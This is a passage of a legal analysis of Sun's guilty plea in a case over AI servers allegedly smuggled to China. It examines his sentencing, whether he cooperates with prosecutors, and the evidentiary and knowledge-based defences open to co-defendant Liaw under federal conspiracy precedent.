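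Sun pleaded guilty to the three conspiracy counts in the March indictment and to a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice. AsiaOne lists the fourth count with the conspiracies, so it was probably conspiracy to obstruct justice, though the wording could also mean obstruction itself.

The origin of the fourth count is unclear. Prosecutors can add a charge by returning to the grand jury or, if the defendant waives his right to an indictment, by filing an information, which they sign themselves. Defendants who have reached a deal often agree to this. A change in Reuters's coverage suggests that there was a new charging document. Its first report of the plea dated the start of the scheme to about 2024, as the Justice Department had in March, but the later version gave October 2023. The reporters may have seen a new document, or they may have reread the old one.

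It is also unclear what conduct the count covers. The most likely is Sun's alleged conduct around the December 2025 inspection, when he is accused of relabelling dummy servers and lying to a BIS officer, but it could be something the original indictment left out.

A federal judge may not accept a guilty plea without finding that the facts support it, so Sun must have given or accepted some account of what he did. Press reports list the charges but do not quote that account. The Supreme Court held in McCarthy v. United States (1969) that a defendant who pleads guilty admits every element of the offence, so Sun has admitted that he agreed with at least one other person to send controlled servers to China without a licence, and that he knew this was illegal. He has also admitted agreeing to obstruct the government by deceit.

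Sun has not necessarily admitted the rest of the prosecutors' story, because the $2.5 billion, the thousands of dummy servers and the hair dryer are not elements of any of the three original charges. The plea alone also does not identify his partners, since a conspiracy with Broker-1 or an executive of Company-1 would be enough to support it. The reports do not mention Sun naming Liaw in court, and they surely would have if he had.

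### The sentence and the deal with prosecutors

The court is due to sentence Sun on September 8, 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The original three counts carry up to 30 years in total. The fourth would add five to 20 years, depending on which obstruction statute prosecutors used.

The likely sentence is much shorter. A guilty plea usually lowers the guidelines' starting range for evading national security controls to between four and five years, though the obstruction could raise it again. Judges must also consider whether a sentence will deter others, and prosecutors have plenty of material to argue that deterrence is needed. Constantin notes that a week before Sun's plea, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

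Sun pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors, but Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the details of any cooperation have not been disclosed. A plea agreement sets out which charges the defendant admits and often the sentencing range both sides will propose. A cooperation agreement also requires the defendant to tell investigators what he knows and testify if asked. In return, prosecutors can ask the judge for a lower sentence.

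No published report establishes that Sun agreed to cooperate. The sealed documents and the sentencing date, six months after Liaw's trial is due to begin, could be signs of cooperation, because courts often sentence cooperating witnesses after they testify. But courts also seal documents for other reasons, and a judge may want to hear the trial evidence about the size of the scheme before deciding how large a part Sun played in it. Sun's lawyer declined to comment on the plea.

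### What the plea does to the case against Liaw

Sun's plea establishes his own guilt, unless the court lets him withdraw it before sentencing, which is unlikely. It does not prove anything against Liaw. In Kirby v. United States (1899), the government tried a man for receiving stolen postage stamps and used the thieves' convictions to prove that the stamps were stolen. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he had never had the chance to question the witnesses against the thieves. Prosecutors therefore cannot use Sun's conviction to prove even that a conspiracy existed, and must prove it with evidence that Liaw's lawyers can challenge.

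They cannot simply read out what Sun told the judge, either. In United States v. McClain (2004), the federal appeals court that covers Manhattan held that a conspirator's statement at his own plea hearing cannot be used against another defendant who has had no chance to cross-examine him. The jury could still see Sun's text messages under the rule on conspirators' messages, because he wrote them while the alleged scheme was under way.

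To use Sun's knowledge more fully, prosecutors would have to call him as a witness, but he will still be awaiting sentencing in March 2027. The Supreme Court held in Mitchell v. United States (1999) that a defendant who has pleaded guilty can still refuse to incriminate himself before he is sentenced. Unless Sun has agreed to testify, he could decline to answer questions from either side. Prosecutors could obtain an order that forces him to speak and bars them from using his answers against him, but they seldom like to rely on an unwilling witness.

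Sun could be valuable to prosecutors. Chang has not appeared in court, and an American subpoena cannot compel foreign executives of Company-1 to travel to New York. Sun is the only other alleged participant known to be before the court. He sent Liaw the text about the 2,107 units that passed the August 2025 audit, and he could say whether Liaw knew the units were fake when Liaw called the result "spectacular". If Sun said Liaw knew, that ambiguous message would become one of the most damaging in the case. But Sun could also say that he had fooled Liaw along with everyone else.

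Liaw's lawyers could attack Sun's credibility in cross-examination. Sun faces prison, so he would have a reason to please prosecutors, who can recommend a shorter sentence. Under Giglio v. United States (1972), prosecutors would have to disclose any promises they had made him. He has admitted conspiring to deceive the government, and prosecutors accuse him of posing as "Michael" from a law firm. A defence lawyer could ask the jury why they should believe a man who lied to a federal officer in a warehouse.

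Juries may still believe such witnesses. In Caminetti v. United States (1917), the Supreme Court advised judges to warn jurors about accomplice testimony but allowed convictions that rested on it. Sun's account would be most persuasive where the texts support it. It would probably help less with events in 2024, which came before most of his own alleged acts.

### Whether Liaw directed Company-1

The U.S. Department of Justice says that Liaw and Chang "directed" executives of Company-1 to place orders. Prosecutors do not have to prove this to convict Liaw, since someone who joins a conspiracy is guilty even if another person runs it. But proof that he directed the orders would be strong evidence that he knew the company was not the real customer, because a buyer normally decides for itself how many servers it needs.

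The reported evidence includes Liaw's messages urging a Company-1 executive to hurry, and the claim that he was placing new orders within days of the August audit. The alleged orders are more suggestive, because a seller's executive does not usually place the customer's orders. But Nvidia's chips were scarce, and an honest sales executive might well have told a large customer how many servers it could have and pressed it to order before someone else did. Jurors would find that explanation harder to accept if the quantities in Liaw's messages matched what brokers had just promised to buyers in China. The Justice Department's announcement does not quote any messages that show such a match.

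### Whether he knew where the servers were going

The most important dispute is over where Liaw believed the servers would go. If he believed that Company-1 would run them in Southeast Asia, he did not conspire to send them to China, even if he pushed hard for the sales.

Prosecutors can point to Liaw's dealings with brokers who had Chinese customers, and to the Company-1 executive who expressed worry to him after reading about smuggling arrests. They also say that he and Chang worked to lift the compliance holds. None of this is conclusive. A broker with customers in China may also have lawful business elsewhere, and *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* attributes the false leases and the "friendly" auditor to Chang, not to Liaw. But jurors may combine pieces of evidence that would be weak separately, and they will probably doubt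 that Liaw had an innocent reason for every one.

Liaw's defence on this point would have almost no chance of succeeding if he wrote or answered the encrypted messages about delivery addresses. If only Chang, Sun and the brokers exchanged them, the messages would mainly prove what the others knew.

### Whether he meant to help

Even knowledge alone might not be enough. In United States v. Falcone (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers did not join the distillers' conspiracy merely by knowing what the buyers were doing. Three years later, in Direct Sales Co. v. United States, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a doctor far more morphine than his practice could use. Because morphine was a restricted product and the company had encouraged large orders, the Court concluded that a jury could infer from the sales that the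 company wanted the illegal trade to succeed.

Liaw's position would look much more like the drug company's. AI servers are restricted goods, at least for China, and Company-1 allegedly bought far more of them than it had room to run. Prosecutors also say that Liaw pressed for more sales and helped remove obstacles inside Super Micro. If they can prove that he knew the destination, he would have trouble claiming that he was a supplier indifferent to what his customer did with the servers.

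He is unlikely to succeed by claiming ignorance of the law, given his attention to the May 2025 deadline. He could argue that he thought the sales were legal because Super Micro's compliance staff had approved them. That defence would work only if he believed what the staff had been told, and prosecutors say he helped to mislead them.

### The defence so far

Liaw denies the charges, but his lawyers have revealed little about their defence. His lawyer did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Sun's plea. Revealing little before trial is normal, because a defendant does not have to prove anything and an early account gives prosecutors months to look for mistakes in it. The June argument about Super Micro's documents suggests that the defence is at least interested in what other people at the company knew and did.

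Liaw could develop that defence in two ways. He could say that Chang and Sun deceived him as they deceived the compliance team. This fits the allegations about the leases, but the jury would have to accept that a co-founder in regular contact with the customer and the brokers noticed no more than the staff in California did. Alternatively, he could say that senior people at Super Micro understood the trade and let it continue. That might weaken the company's claim to be a victim, but it would not make the exports legal, and it would be awkward to combine with a claim that he knew nothing.

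Some shareholders already argue that people other than the three defendants knew about the sales. On November 19, Morales (2026) reported in *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's wife knew about illicit China sales* that a civil suit claims Cenly Chen, Super Micro's former chief growth officer, must have known about them. Chen is married to Jay Puri, an outgoing Nvidia vice president. The March indictment does not charge her. A civil complaint is only an accusation, so Liaw's lawyers could not present it to the jury as proof and would need documents or witnesses. Evidence that Chen knew would help Liaw only if it also made his own innocence more believable.
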